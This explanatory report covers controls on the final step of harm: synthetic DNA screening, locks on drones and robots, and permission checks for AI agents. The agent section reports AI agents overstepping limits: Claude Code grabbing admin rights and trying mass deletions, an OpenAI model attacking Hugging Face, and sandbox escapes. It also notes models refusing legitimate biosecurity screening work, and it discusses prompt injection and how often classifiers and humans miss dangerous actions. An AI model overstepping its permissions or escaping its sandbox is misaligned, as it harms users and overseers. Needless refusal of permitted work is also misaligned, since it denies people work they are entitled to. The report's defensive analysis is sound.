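Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relayed in Chinese what several scientists told the journal *Science* about the policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed it but said some of the key wording was vague. He hoped the policy would lead suppliers to screen every customer, including those without federal money.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rule for benchtop synthesizers applies only to new machines. Many older machines are already in use, and the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks. A machine can last for years, so this gap will close slowly. The funder Sentinel Bio considers secure synthesizers necessary to its plans. Yet the day after the policy came out, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, as far as they could tell, nobody was working on the problem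 full-time.

NIST has to write standards, verify screeners, maintain the list and run the red teams, all "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said NIST had a great deal to do in a short time and might not get the money. The policy depends on this work, because a supplier can't use a verified screener until NIST has verified one. A future administration could also revise the policy without asking Congress.

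Gronvall objected more broadly that people can obtain or alter dangerous pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. She supports screening but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural outbreaks too.

### Bills in Congress and measures abroad

Two bipartisan bills could extend screening requirements to private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced one of them, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), in January 2026. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, it would require every supplier that sells to US customers to screen orders. It would also set up audits and adversarial tests, and require a review of the government's biosecurity powers.

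The House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) describes it as a bill to improve the security of synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce" and lists it as being in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. A law based on commerce can cover a sale between two private companies, which a condition on research grants can't.

NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills. The merged bill would extend verified screening and customer checks to resellers, manufacturers of benchtop machines and sales to foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors would probably have to introduce the merged bill in the next Congress.

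The politics are unusually favourable, since large US suppliers have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market and impose the same costs on competitors who currently skip the checks. Researchers, technologists and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) in June.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) compares the different approaches taken by the UK, the European Union and the United States. The UK's voluntary guidance of October 2024 asks suppliers to screen sequences and customers. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would make screening compulsory for every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the EU. Suppliers would also have to assess whether a customer has a legitimate need.

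| Measure | Status | Who has to comply | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, NSTM-6 | Issued November 2026, full force October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Tests by NIST, loss of funding |
| US, S. 3741 | Bill | All suppliers selling to US customers | Audits and adversarial tests |
| UK guidance | Published October 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | None |
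| EU Biotech Act | Proposal, adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses making or selling in the EU | Audits by member states, fines of up to 5% of global annual revenue |

Mehta and Hopkins argue that a US screening law would have effects well beyond the United States. American customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and any foreign supplier that wanted their business would have to comply. They estimate that such a law could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. That estimate is plausible only if foreign suppliers screen all their customers, not just the American ones. China has no national screening policy, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the industry consortium and attest that they screen.

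### How well the software recognises dangerous sequences

The comparison step depends on an order resembling something already in the database. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested how screening handles proteins redesigned by AI. The Microsoft-led team used open-source design software to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the sequences through four screening tools.

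Thousands of the variants went undetected. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the tools' developers on updates, and the updated tools flagged about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work like the original protein. The researchers judged this by computer and didn't make any of the proteins. A later laboratory study, which used harmless proteins as stand-ins, suggested that the design software might not be good enough to keep a protein working and also get it past the updated tools.

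NSTM-6 requires screening down to 50 nucleotides, much shorter than a typical gene, so the tools also have to recognise short pieces of a redesigned sequence. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested this on the same four tools in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026). They took 5,505 sequences of concern, nearly all AI redesigns, and 1,036 harmless sequences for comparison. They divided each sequence into pieces of eight lengths, from 25 to 200 nucleotides, and counted it as flagged if a tool flagged any of its pieces.

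They scored the tools with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which accounts for both missed threats and false alarms:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences that the tool classified correctly. FP is the number of harmless sequences it flagged, and FN is the number of dangerous ones it missed. A perfect tool scores 1, and random classification scores about 0.

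At 50 nucleotides, the scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. A tool that correctly classified 94% of the dangerous sequences and 94% of the harmless ones would score about 0.8 on this set, and one that correctly classified 81% of each would score about 0.5.

The real tools' errors were less evenly split. Two of the four tools performed about as well on pieces of around 50 nucleotides as on full-length sequences. The third missed too many dangerous sequences, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones. Newer versions of the last two did better.

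The tools did well, but the test set made them look somewhat better than they are. The researchers included a redesigned sequence only if at least three of the four tools had already flagged it at full length. The study therefore measures how much detection drops when a tool sees only short pieces, and it leaves out most of the designs the tools found hardest. The harmless sequences were also mostly AI redesigns, so the false-alarm rates may differ from those for a supplier's ordinary orders.

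The range of scores also shows why NIST's verification matters. Before these tests, all four tools had shown they could detect natural sequences of concern at 50 nucleotides or less. A supplier choosing among them on that evidence would have had no reason to expect their results on redesigned sequences to differ so much.

Wittmann and colleagues expect comparison with known sequences to become less effective as design software improves. They want tools that predict what a sequence does, but say none is ready for use. Even such tools might not work on the shortest pieces of DNA, so a reviewer would probably need to consider the customer and the rest of the order for those.

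Monrad and colleagues, who fund work on screening, also warn that screening could become less robust than they had hoped. By 2030, they aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the second figure refers only to suppliers that screen, about 28% of all suppliers could still fail even if both targets were met.

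### What the customer check has to do

Even software that recognised every dangerous sequence couldn't tell a vaccine laboratory from an attacker ordering the same sequence. The risk also depends on "who is ordering it and why", according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*.

Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders, one of them from an attacker who wants a dangerous sequence, and its software flags 95% of such attackers and 1% of honest customers. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 95, which raises the odds that a customer is an attacker from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,050. If the software never missed a dangerous sequence, the ratio would rise only to 100 and the odds to about 1 in 1,000. The improvement is worthwhile because 5% of attackers could otherwise get the DNA without any review, but it barely helps a reviewer distinguish attackers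 from honest customers among the flagged orders.

Reducing false alarms would help more. If half of the flagged honest orders contained nothing dangerous, better software could clear them and roughly double the odds that a flagged order came from an attacker. The other half would come from laboratories that want the dangerous sequence. For those orders the sequence has a likelihood ratio of 1, as with the drone's lifting test, and only facts about the customer can distinguish these orders from an attacker's.

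Suppose the reviewers refuse 90% of the attackers whose orders reach them and 2% of the honest customers. They would then refuse about 20 honest customers for every 100,000 orders, and the whole procedure would stop an attacker about 86% of the time. At £73 per flagged order, reviews for those 100,000 orders would cost about £73,000, or 73 pence per order received. That is little to spend on preventing a pandemic, but a company selling short pieces of DNA cheaply would notice the expense.

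The 90% is probably too high. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* reports a red-team study in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped enough to reconstruct it, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the consortium. The study tested the whole procedure, so some of the orders may never have reached a human reviewer. Even so, if those suppliers also filled 99% of honest orders, a completed order had a likelihood ratio of about 0.96, which makes it no better as evidence than the signed promise in the export example. The test came before NSTM-6, which gives suppliers a financial reason to do better.

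Acelas and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to check customers. They compiled profiles of 41 real researchers and paired each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. Five AI models and two human experts then checked each researcher's employer, institution, email domain and sanctions status, and looked for relevant earlier work. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to specialist databases, made the right decision on 90.2% of the checks that could raise a flag, compared with 89.0% for the humans. Including a person's review of the model's findings, it cost $1.18 per customer instead of $14.04. (Neither figure includes any later correspondence with the customer, which may explain why both are so far below £73.)

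Acelas and colleagues had to exclude several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because these models often refused the task on biosecurity grounds, even though its purpose was to help catch attackers.

The savings could make customer checks affordable for small suppliers. But the researchers in the profiles weren't trying to deceive anyone, so the 90% figure measures how accurately a screener checks public facts. Acelas and colleagues also tested one invented customer. All ten combinations of model and search tools identified most of the warning signs, but eight accepted the customer's fabricated company as genuine. One example can't establish an error rate, but it is a good reason to have a person decide whether to ship, as Acelas and colleagues recommend.

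Relying on public facts also disadvantages honest people with little online record. A student, a new company or a scientist at a small university in a poor country may have no publications. If reviewers treat missing evidence as suspicious, these customers will face most of the delays, but if they overlook it, an attacker with no record gets the same benefit of the doubt.

Reviewers can instead use documents from third parties. A biosafety approval usually means a committee has read the research plan and considered how the laboratory will contain the organism, which a DNA supplier can't do for £73. A register of licensed pathogen laboratories would give reviewers another independent source, and those who manage access to biology models could use the same evidence before anyone designs a sequence.

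These checks can show that a customer is qualified to do legitimate work with the DNA, but not that the customer will do it. A scientist with a real job, a real approval and a harmful purpose could pass all of them. The supplier would then have only its record of the order, which might help investigators find the scientist afterwards.

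## Controlling the last step in robotics: payloads, release and arming

A DNA supplier can refuse an order before the customer has the DNA, but a robot's manufacturer has usually handed over the machine long before anyone does harm with it. A control built into the robot therefore has to keep working while the robot belongs to someone who might want to remove the control.

### Where a robot's last step lies

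A robot's last step can involve up to four events. Someone attaches a payload to the machine, a mechanism releases it, a signal arms it so that it can explode or fire, and someone decides to engage a particular target. A control can act on any of these events.

| | Crop-spraying drone | Armed drone | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload mount | Holds a tank | Holds a munition | The manufacturer, if the mount accepts only approved parts |
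| Release mechanism | Opens a valve | Opens a hook | The pilot, or the flight software |
| Arming | None | Makes the munition able to explode | Whoever makes or supplies the munition |
| Decision to engage | Choice of field | Choice of target | The pilot or a commander, unless software chooses |

Arming is the step that most clearly separates an armed drone from a crop sprayer, which has nothing to arm. The arming parts belong to the munition, so the drone's manufacturer is rarely involved, and the step falls under laws on explosives and firearms. These laws do a lot to keep weapons off civilian robots, but they don't restrain an army, which has its own munitions. Controls on arming also don't stop a drone from spraying poison, because a tank of poison doesn't need to be armed.

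### Civilian drones at war

Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Both armies in Ukraine do this on a far larger scale. Soldiers there rely heavily on the DJI Mavic 3 Pro, a consumer camera drone, for reconnaissance and bombing, according to Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*.

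Farm drones have also been used as bombers. Russians use the nickname "Baba Yaga" for Ukraine's heavy night bombers, which include converted crop sprayers as well as aircraft built for war. In Myanmar, both the army and its opponents have dropped bombs from agricultural drones.

The range, lifting power and navigation of these aircraft stay much as the manufacturer designed them, so a capability test would give much the same result before the sale as after many bombing missions. DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept getting its drones through resellers and volunteers.

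### Geofencing

A geofence compares the drone's satellite position with a map of restricted zones. DJI's system warned the pilot near such a zone and stopped the drone from entering it (Fortune, 2015). In a version DJI announced that year, a pilot with a verified account could unlock some zones. A surveyor with permission could then work near an airport, and DJI had a record of who had requested the unlock.

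On 13 January 2025 DJI stopped blocking these flights in the United States. DJI (2025) said its apps would now show official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and label the former no-fly zones "Enhanced Warning Zones". The pilot can dismiss the warning and fly on. DJI had made similar changes in the EU the year before.

DJI had introduced geofencing voluntarily in 2013, when few countries had formal drone rules. According to PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025), the company argued that regulators now define the zones and can enforce them more easily through Remote ID, a radio broadcast of a drone's identity and position. DJI added that its old map followed an international airport template that didn't always match the FAA's data, so pilots were unsure where they could fly.

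That is a good reason to replace the map, but it doesn't explain why DJI also removed the block, since it could have enforced the FAA's zones instead. DJI answered that the operator bears the final responsibility. That is true in law, but it does little to protect the passengers of an aircraft if a careless operator's drone hits it.

The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) drew attention to a collision between a DJI drone and a firefighting plane near Los Angeles. It happened on 9 January, four days before DJI removed the zones, so their removal can't have caused it. The drone pilot's lawyers later said he had relied on the drone's geofencing, which hadn't stopped him. The authorities had closed the airspace at short notice because of the fires, and a geofence can enforce a temporary closure only if someone adds it to the map and the drone receives the update.

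Geofencing works best when the location makes a flight dangerous, as at an airport. In a war, location is much weaker evidence of danger. In 2017 DJI drew no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was using the company's drones. The zones would also have blocked a journalist filming the same street, while a fighter could get around them with altered software. Geofencing also depends on satellite signals, which armies jam. If a drone that loses its position refuses to fly, many honest pilots would be grounded. If it keeps flying, an attacker has an easy way past the geofence.

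### Locked firmware and payload mounts

Manufacturers can lock a drone's firmware, the software that runs its hardware, so that it accepts only updates with the manufacturer's digital signature. They can also lock the payload mount so that it supplies power and commands only to attachments that identify themselves as approved. These locks stop a buyer from casually removing a height limit or plugging in an untested device, but they have held up poorly against more persistent users. Hobbyists were sharing ways to remove DJI's flight limits by 2017, and soldiers in Ukraine fly drones with modified firmware.

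The payload lock has a more basic problem, because an attachment that needs only lift from the drone never has to identify itself. The flight software could still detect a change in weight. A crop sprayer gets lighter over several minutes, whereas a drone that drops a grenade gets lighter at once, as does one that delivers medicine or drops a lifebelt to a swimmer. A manufacturer of spraying drones could reasonably ground any aircraft that suddenly lost weight away from a registered field, but only after the first drop. A manufacturer of delivery drones couldn't use this rule, because ordinary deliveries would trigger it.

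A manufacturer could also keep the power to disable its robots remotely, but anyone who stole that access could disable or take over every robot the company had sold. A related weakness has already appeared in the Go1, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree. According to Caixin Global (2025), Unitree reset the administrator password on affected robots in March 2025 and shut down a connected cloud service because of security concerns. The next month, foreign media reported that the Go1 contained a "backdoor", or hidden means of access. A hospital or police force might reasonably prefer a robot that nobody else can switch off.

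### Safety interlocks and the EU Machinery Regulation

Factory robots have had controls on the last step for decades. An industrial arm usually works behind a fence, and opening the gate triggers an interlock that stops the arm. When a technician has to work inside the fence, the arm moves slowly, and only while the technician holds a switch halfway down. The arm stops if the technician lets go or squeezes hard, as a frightened person might. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, covers protections like these.

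These interlocks are good at detecting a person in danger, but they can't detect what the machine is being used for. An arm welding a car door and an arm welding part of a rocket launcher would both stop for an open gate. Even owners with no wish to hurt anyone bypass interlocks. In 2006 the federation of German accident insurers estimated that more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines were out of action at least some of the time, often because they slowed the work.

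The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. (Some guides still give 14 January, an error in the first published text that the EU soon corrected.) Manufacturers will have to design control systems that withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks by third parties. Connecting another device must not create a hazard, and the machine must keep evidence of any changes to software that its safety depends on.

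A company can take on the manufacturer's legal duties if it modifies a machine in a way the manufacturer didn't plan and so creates a new hazard. This rule is useful against firms that sell robot dogs with unsafe attachments, but it doesn't cover a private owner who alters a machine for personal use. The regulation also excludes weapons and machines built specially for the military or police. It mainly protects owners and bystanders from accidents and outside hackers, and wasn't designed to stop an owner who wants the machine to be dangerous.

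### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022 six companies promised not to arm their general-purpose robots: Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree (Crowe, 2022, *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*). In the pledge, published by Boston Dynamics as *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, they also promised not to support anyone else who arms the robots. They said they would review customers' intended uses "when possible" and explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They said they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

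Owners had already armed some of these companies' robots. A video from July 2022 showed a Unitree robot firing a weapon, and Air Force Times (2022) reported that a Russian hoverbike manufacturer had apparently armed it. After Russian media showed a Go1 with a rocket launcher, Unitree blamed resellers and told the South China Morning Post that it couldn't trace the robot's origin.

Armed Unitree robots have kept appearing since the pledge. Kharon, a company that sells data on business risks, reports that US Marines tested one with a rocket launcher in November 2023. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed another firing a rifle mounted on its back during an exercise with Cambodian troops. An army video from April 2025 showed a rifle on a Go2, a model that costs $1,600 according to *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs* (Martina, 2026). That July, one robot with a rifle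 and another with a rocket launcher took part in a training exercise at a college in Chongqing. *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an armed version of a newer robot with wheels on its legs appeared in drills in Mongolia in mid-2026.

Unitree denies any part in the military use of its robots. After the Cambodian exercise, it said it had no "contractual or business relationship with any military-related parties", the NZ Herald reported. In 2025 it blamed third parties for all the military modifications, according to ThreatBeat. Both statements may be true, since none of the footage shows who fitted the weapons or sold the robots to the army.

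The promise to review customers looks weaker. Kharon found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held licences for classified defence work. One of them, North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022, two months after the pledge, that it wanted its Unitree purchase for "weapon science and technology". If Unitree saw the documents, it had an obvious reason to refuse the sale. But if the order came through a reseller, Unitree may never have seen them, and the pledge's "when possible" wording would excuse it.

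Low prices make such reviews harder. Boston Dynamics charges about $75,000 for its robot dog, Spot, so a $100 check on the customer would add little more than 0.1% to the price. The same check would add 6% to the price of Unitree's Go2. Unitree also sells robots on Amazon, where buyers don't have to explain what a robot is for. Of the signatories, Unitree had the least opportunity to review its customers and also the most customers, with more than 60% of the world market for four-legged robots by 2023.

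Outsiders can't easily check whether a signatory is keeping the pledge. Austin Wang of the research organisation RAND told Kharon that, under Chinese rules introduced in March 2025, Unitree would break the law by disclosing what it knew about the army's use of its robots. The pledge also doesn't bind companies that never signed it. Ghost Robotics sells robot dogs to the US and allied governments, and arms manufacturers have fitted guns to them. Its chief executive has said the company won't dictate how government customers use the robots.

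The pledge keeps six companies from openly selling armed robots and gives their employees something to cite if a manager proposes one. But it covers only the companies' own conduct, so it can't prevent others from arming the robots. The promised technical features could have done more, but none stopped a robot from firing in these cases.

### Human authorization of weapons

When an army builds a robot as a weapon, the payload is known to be harmful, so the control has to separate lawful targets from unlawful ones. The usual proposal is that a person should approve each attack. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without such approval.

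US policy doesn't go that far. The defence department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some systems are exempt from this review, including supervised ones that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast for a person to handle individually. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive is internal policy, so the department can withdraw it whenever it wants.

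How well human approval prevents mistaken strikes depends on what the person can see and how long they have. Suppose targeting software proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them civilians, and an officer must approve every strike. At two minutes per target, the officer might reject 45 of the 50 civilian targets, leaving 5 mistakes, but the review would take 33 hours. At ten seconds per target, it would take less than three hours, but the officer might reject only 10, leaving 40 mistakes.

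The timing of the pilot's last decision also matters. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot during the final approach, so developers have built drones that can follow a chosen target without the link. If a drone flying at 20 metres a second loses contact 600 metres from its target, 30 seconds pass between the pilot's last possible decision and the impact, long enough for a child to walk into the street. The original text of Directive 3000.09 addressed part of this problem by barring a semi-autonomous drone that lost contact from picking a new target by itself, though the drone could still attack the target an operator had already chosen.

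Countries have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for 14 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening formal negotiations. Most countries supported work towards a new treaty, but decisions under the convention need consensus, so one objection can block them.

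Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night in detail. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. By about two in the morning, the draft called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

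The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to draw up a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", while campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The countries did not commit to binding rules, and Russia or the United States can veto such rules in 2028. The laws of war still apply to these weapons, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, but the agreement does not require a person to approve an attack.

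The countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. Compliance would also be harder to check. An inspector can count landmines in a warehouse, but a drone that waits for human approval and one that doesn't may differ only in a software setting, which the owner could change the day after the inspection. A requirement for human approval is therefore most useful inside an army that wants to follow it, where it can prevent mistakes and make someone accountable for each attack.

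### When the owner holds the hardware

The main objection to all these controls on civilian robots is that the owner can remove them or add an actuator the manufacturer never supplied. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 drone flights a year head for restricted airspace, 900 of them flown by careless pilots and 100 by people who intend harm. Suppose also that a geofence stops 90% of the careless flights but only 10% of the deliberate ones, because most of the pilots who intend harm know how to disable it.

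The geofence stops 820 flights, or 82%. But if a deliberate flight does 50 times as much harm as a careless one, total harm falls by only 22%, from 5,900 units to 4,590. The 82% gives an aviation regulator worried about accidents good reason to want DJI's block back, but a stadium's head of security should plan around the 22% and not count on the drone's manufacturer to stop an attack.

Physical locks have an advantage over software locks because an owner has to defeat them separately on each machine, whereas anyone can easily copy software that removes a geofence once somebody has written it. If defeating a physical lock took two hours, converting 10,000 drones would take 20,000 hours, or about ten people working for a year. That would inconvenience an army but not stop it, and it would delay a lone attacker with one drone by only two hours. The lock would most hinder a small armed group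 that needed hundreds of drones and had few technicians.

Some locks work even against the person who has the device. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that whoever held a weapon couldn't arm it without a code from higher up. The designers buried the lock deep in the weapon, and later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. These locks work because the government that wants them also owns the weapons, guards them and can pay for the engineering. A company that sells a $1,600 robot dog doesn't own or guard it once the customer has taken it home, and can't pay for comparable engineering.

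A robotics company can get closer to that position by operating its own drones and selling spraying or deliveries as a service. Customers then have no access to the release mechanism, and the company can inspect each load before take-off. But farmers have to trust the company to come when their crops need spraying, and many would rather own the drone.

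## Controlling the last step in AI agents: permissions and confirmations

A language model can only produce text, so an AI agent needs other software to do anything else. To send an email, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives the details, such as the recipient and the message. A separate program reads the request and carries it out, and the email isn't sent until it does.

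An AI agent acts through tool calls, which the model requests and a program carries out. A control between the request and the action can allow the call, block it, or hold it until a person responds. Whoever operates the program can check every call and change the rules for all users at once, whereas a drone manufacturer would have to update machines it sold years ago. But anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer also operates the program and can leave out the checks. These controls are therefore mainly useful for agents run by honest people or on a company's own servers.

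### Why vetting the user isn't enough

A DNA supplier or drone manufacturer worries mostly about customers who mean harm. With an agent, an honest user can make a reasonable request and the agent can choose a harmful way to carry it out.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two cases involving staff who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Asked to set up read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. In another session, it tried to shut down processes on roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check blocked both attempts. Vetting the users would not have prevented either attempt, because they hadn't asked for these actions.

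Outsiders can also redirect an agent through prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains text that the model mistakes for an instruction from its user. The user is innocent here too, and the attacker may never have had an account with the agent's developer.

The share of actions that are harmful therefore matters, as well as the share of users who are malicious. Suppose 1 user in 100,000 is a criminal, and 1 in 10,000 of the actions that agents take for honest users does damage. An honest user whose agent takes 200 actions a day can then expect a damaging one every 50 days on average. Checks on users, such as OpenAI's tiers of access for security work, would prevent none of that damage.

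### A purchase from request to execution

Suppose a café owner asks an agent to buy a coffee grinder for at most $400, with delivery by Friday.

Before the agent starts, the owner gives it credentials, the passwords or digital keys for the accounts it will use. Narrow credentials open only what the task needs. A key to one shop account is much safer than access to her main email account, which could be used to reset her other passwords. Narrow credentials keep the agent from misusing her other accounts even when the model does something nobody predicted.

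The agent then looks for a grinder. An allow-list restricts it to sites that the owner has approved, and programmers use similar lists for commands. A block-list permits everything except what is on it. An allow-list is safer because it also blocks sites that nobody thought about, but the owner may miss a better price at an unfamiliar shop.

The agent finds a grinder for $380 and writes a tool call to order it. Delivery adds $35, and the program refuses the order because the $415 total is over the spending limit. The agent then finds one for $340 including delivery. The owner's bank should enforce a limit too, since a virtual card with $400 on it can't pay more even if the agent's software has a fault. A limit on each payment wouldn't be enough, because ten orders at $390 would all pass it and cost her $3,900.

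The shop and the bank also need evidence that the owner agreed. A payment mandate is a digitally signed statement of what she has authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, covers two situations. If the owner is present, she reviews the basket and signs a mandate that fixes the items and the price. If she'll be away, she signs one in advance that states her conditions: a coffee grinder, at most $400, by Friday. Her device signs with a private key that the agent doesn't have, and the bank can check the signature with the matching public key. If the agent changed $400 to $4,000, the signature would no longer match the mandate.

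Mandates are useful because they let a bank check in a fraction of a second whether the owner consented, which is what separates an authorised purchase from an unauthorised one. But a mandate signed in advance leaves the choice of grinder to the agent. A $390 grinder from a shop that never delivers would meet the mandate's price and date at the moment of payment.

The last control is a confirmation, in which the program shows the owner the final details and waits for her answer. The program might reasonably skip this step when buying a grinder, since she can probably return it, but it should ask before making a bank transfer or buying a non-refundable ticket. Once every check has passed, the program sends the order and records the call along with any approval.

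The same approach works for an agent that tests servers. The program that sends its commands could check each target against the addresses in clients' signed agreements and refuse any that isn't listed. Somebody would still have to confirm that each client owns the listed addresses, because one wrong digit could direct the agent to a stranger's server.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run programs without reaching other files or networks. If the agent deletes everything in it, the user loses only a copy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Sandboxes also don't work for tasks meant to change something outside them, such as buying a grinder.

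The isolation has to be real, since telling a model that it is offline does not disconnect it. It wasn't real in the three break-ins during Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case of the same kind, from January 2026, which the company's first search had missed.

One of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that the company paused some work that let models run code or use the internet, then introduced sandboxes and network isolation. OpenAI also built monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. That could end a long attack early, but an agent can place an order or delete a database in seconds, so those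 actions have to be checked before the agent takes them.

### How often people read what they approve

Claude Code used to ask a person before every risky action by default. The problem with this design is that people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, though some of those rejections must have been about taste rather than danger. The gap still suggests that people will exercise judgement when a question covers a whole piece of work and they can understand it without reading code.

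An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real customer database, who might read more carefully. Low stakes don't explain why the rate fell as the testers saw more prompts, though, since the stakes didn't change.

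Many users also turn the prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks disabled. A design that interrupts people constantly can therefore provide less protection than one that rarely asks.

### Automated permission checks

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which an AI model called a classifier reviews tool calls in place of the user and sorts them into safe and risky. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. As claudefa.st's *auto mode* explains, Claude Code first applies the user's own allow and deny rules. It then lets read-only actions through and sends most others to the classifier. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three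 blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

Claude works nine times as long between interruptions, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, which is much more convenient for users. In the experiment, the classifier also did far better than the testers, blocking 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6% while keeping all the interruptions.

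The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

A check also has to let harmless actions through. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports Anthropic's earlier figures for the full system, which blocked 0.4% of actions in real traffic and missed 17% of real "overeager" actions, where Claude went beyond what the user wanted. If the 0.4% is treated as a false-alarm rate, as Anthropic does, the system is about 208 times as likely to block an overeager action as a harmless one (a likelihood ratio of 83 ÷ 0.4).

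Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and 100 of them are dangerous. The classifier blocks 83 of those and about 400 harmless ones. If the program asked the user about each blocked action, she would see about 483 prompts, instead of the 100,000 she would see if it asked about every action. About one in six would be a real danger, which is enough to make the prompts worth reading. The other 17 dangerous actions would go ahead without a prompt.

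The miss rate varies enormously with the test:

| What the test used | Who or what checked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| One clearly dangerous command per session | A person | 86% |
| The same commands | Automated check | 11% |
| Real overeager actions | Automated check, earlier version | 17% |
| Artificial attacks by an outside company | Automated check, before and after changes | 12%, then 7% |
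| 128 tasks with ambiguous permission | Automated check, earlier version | 81% |

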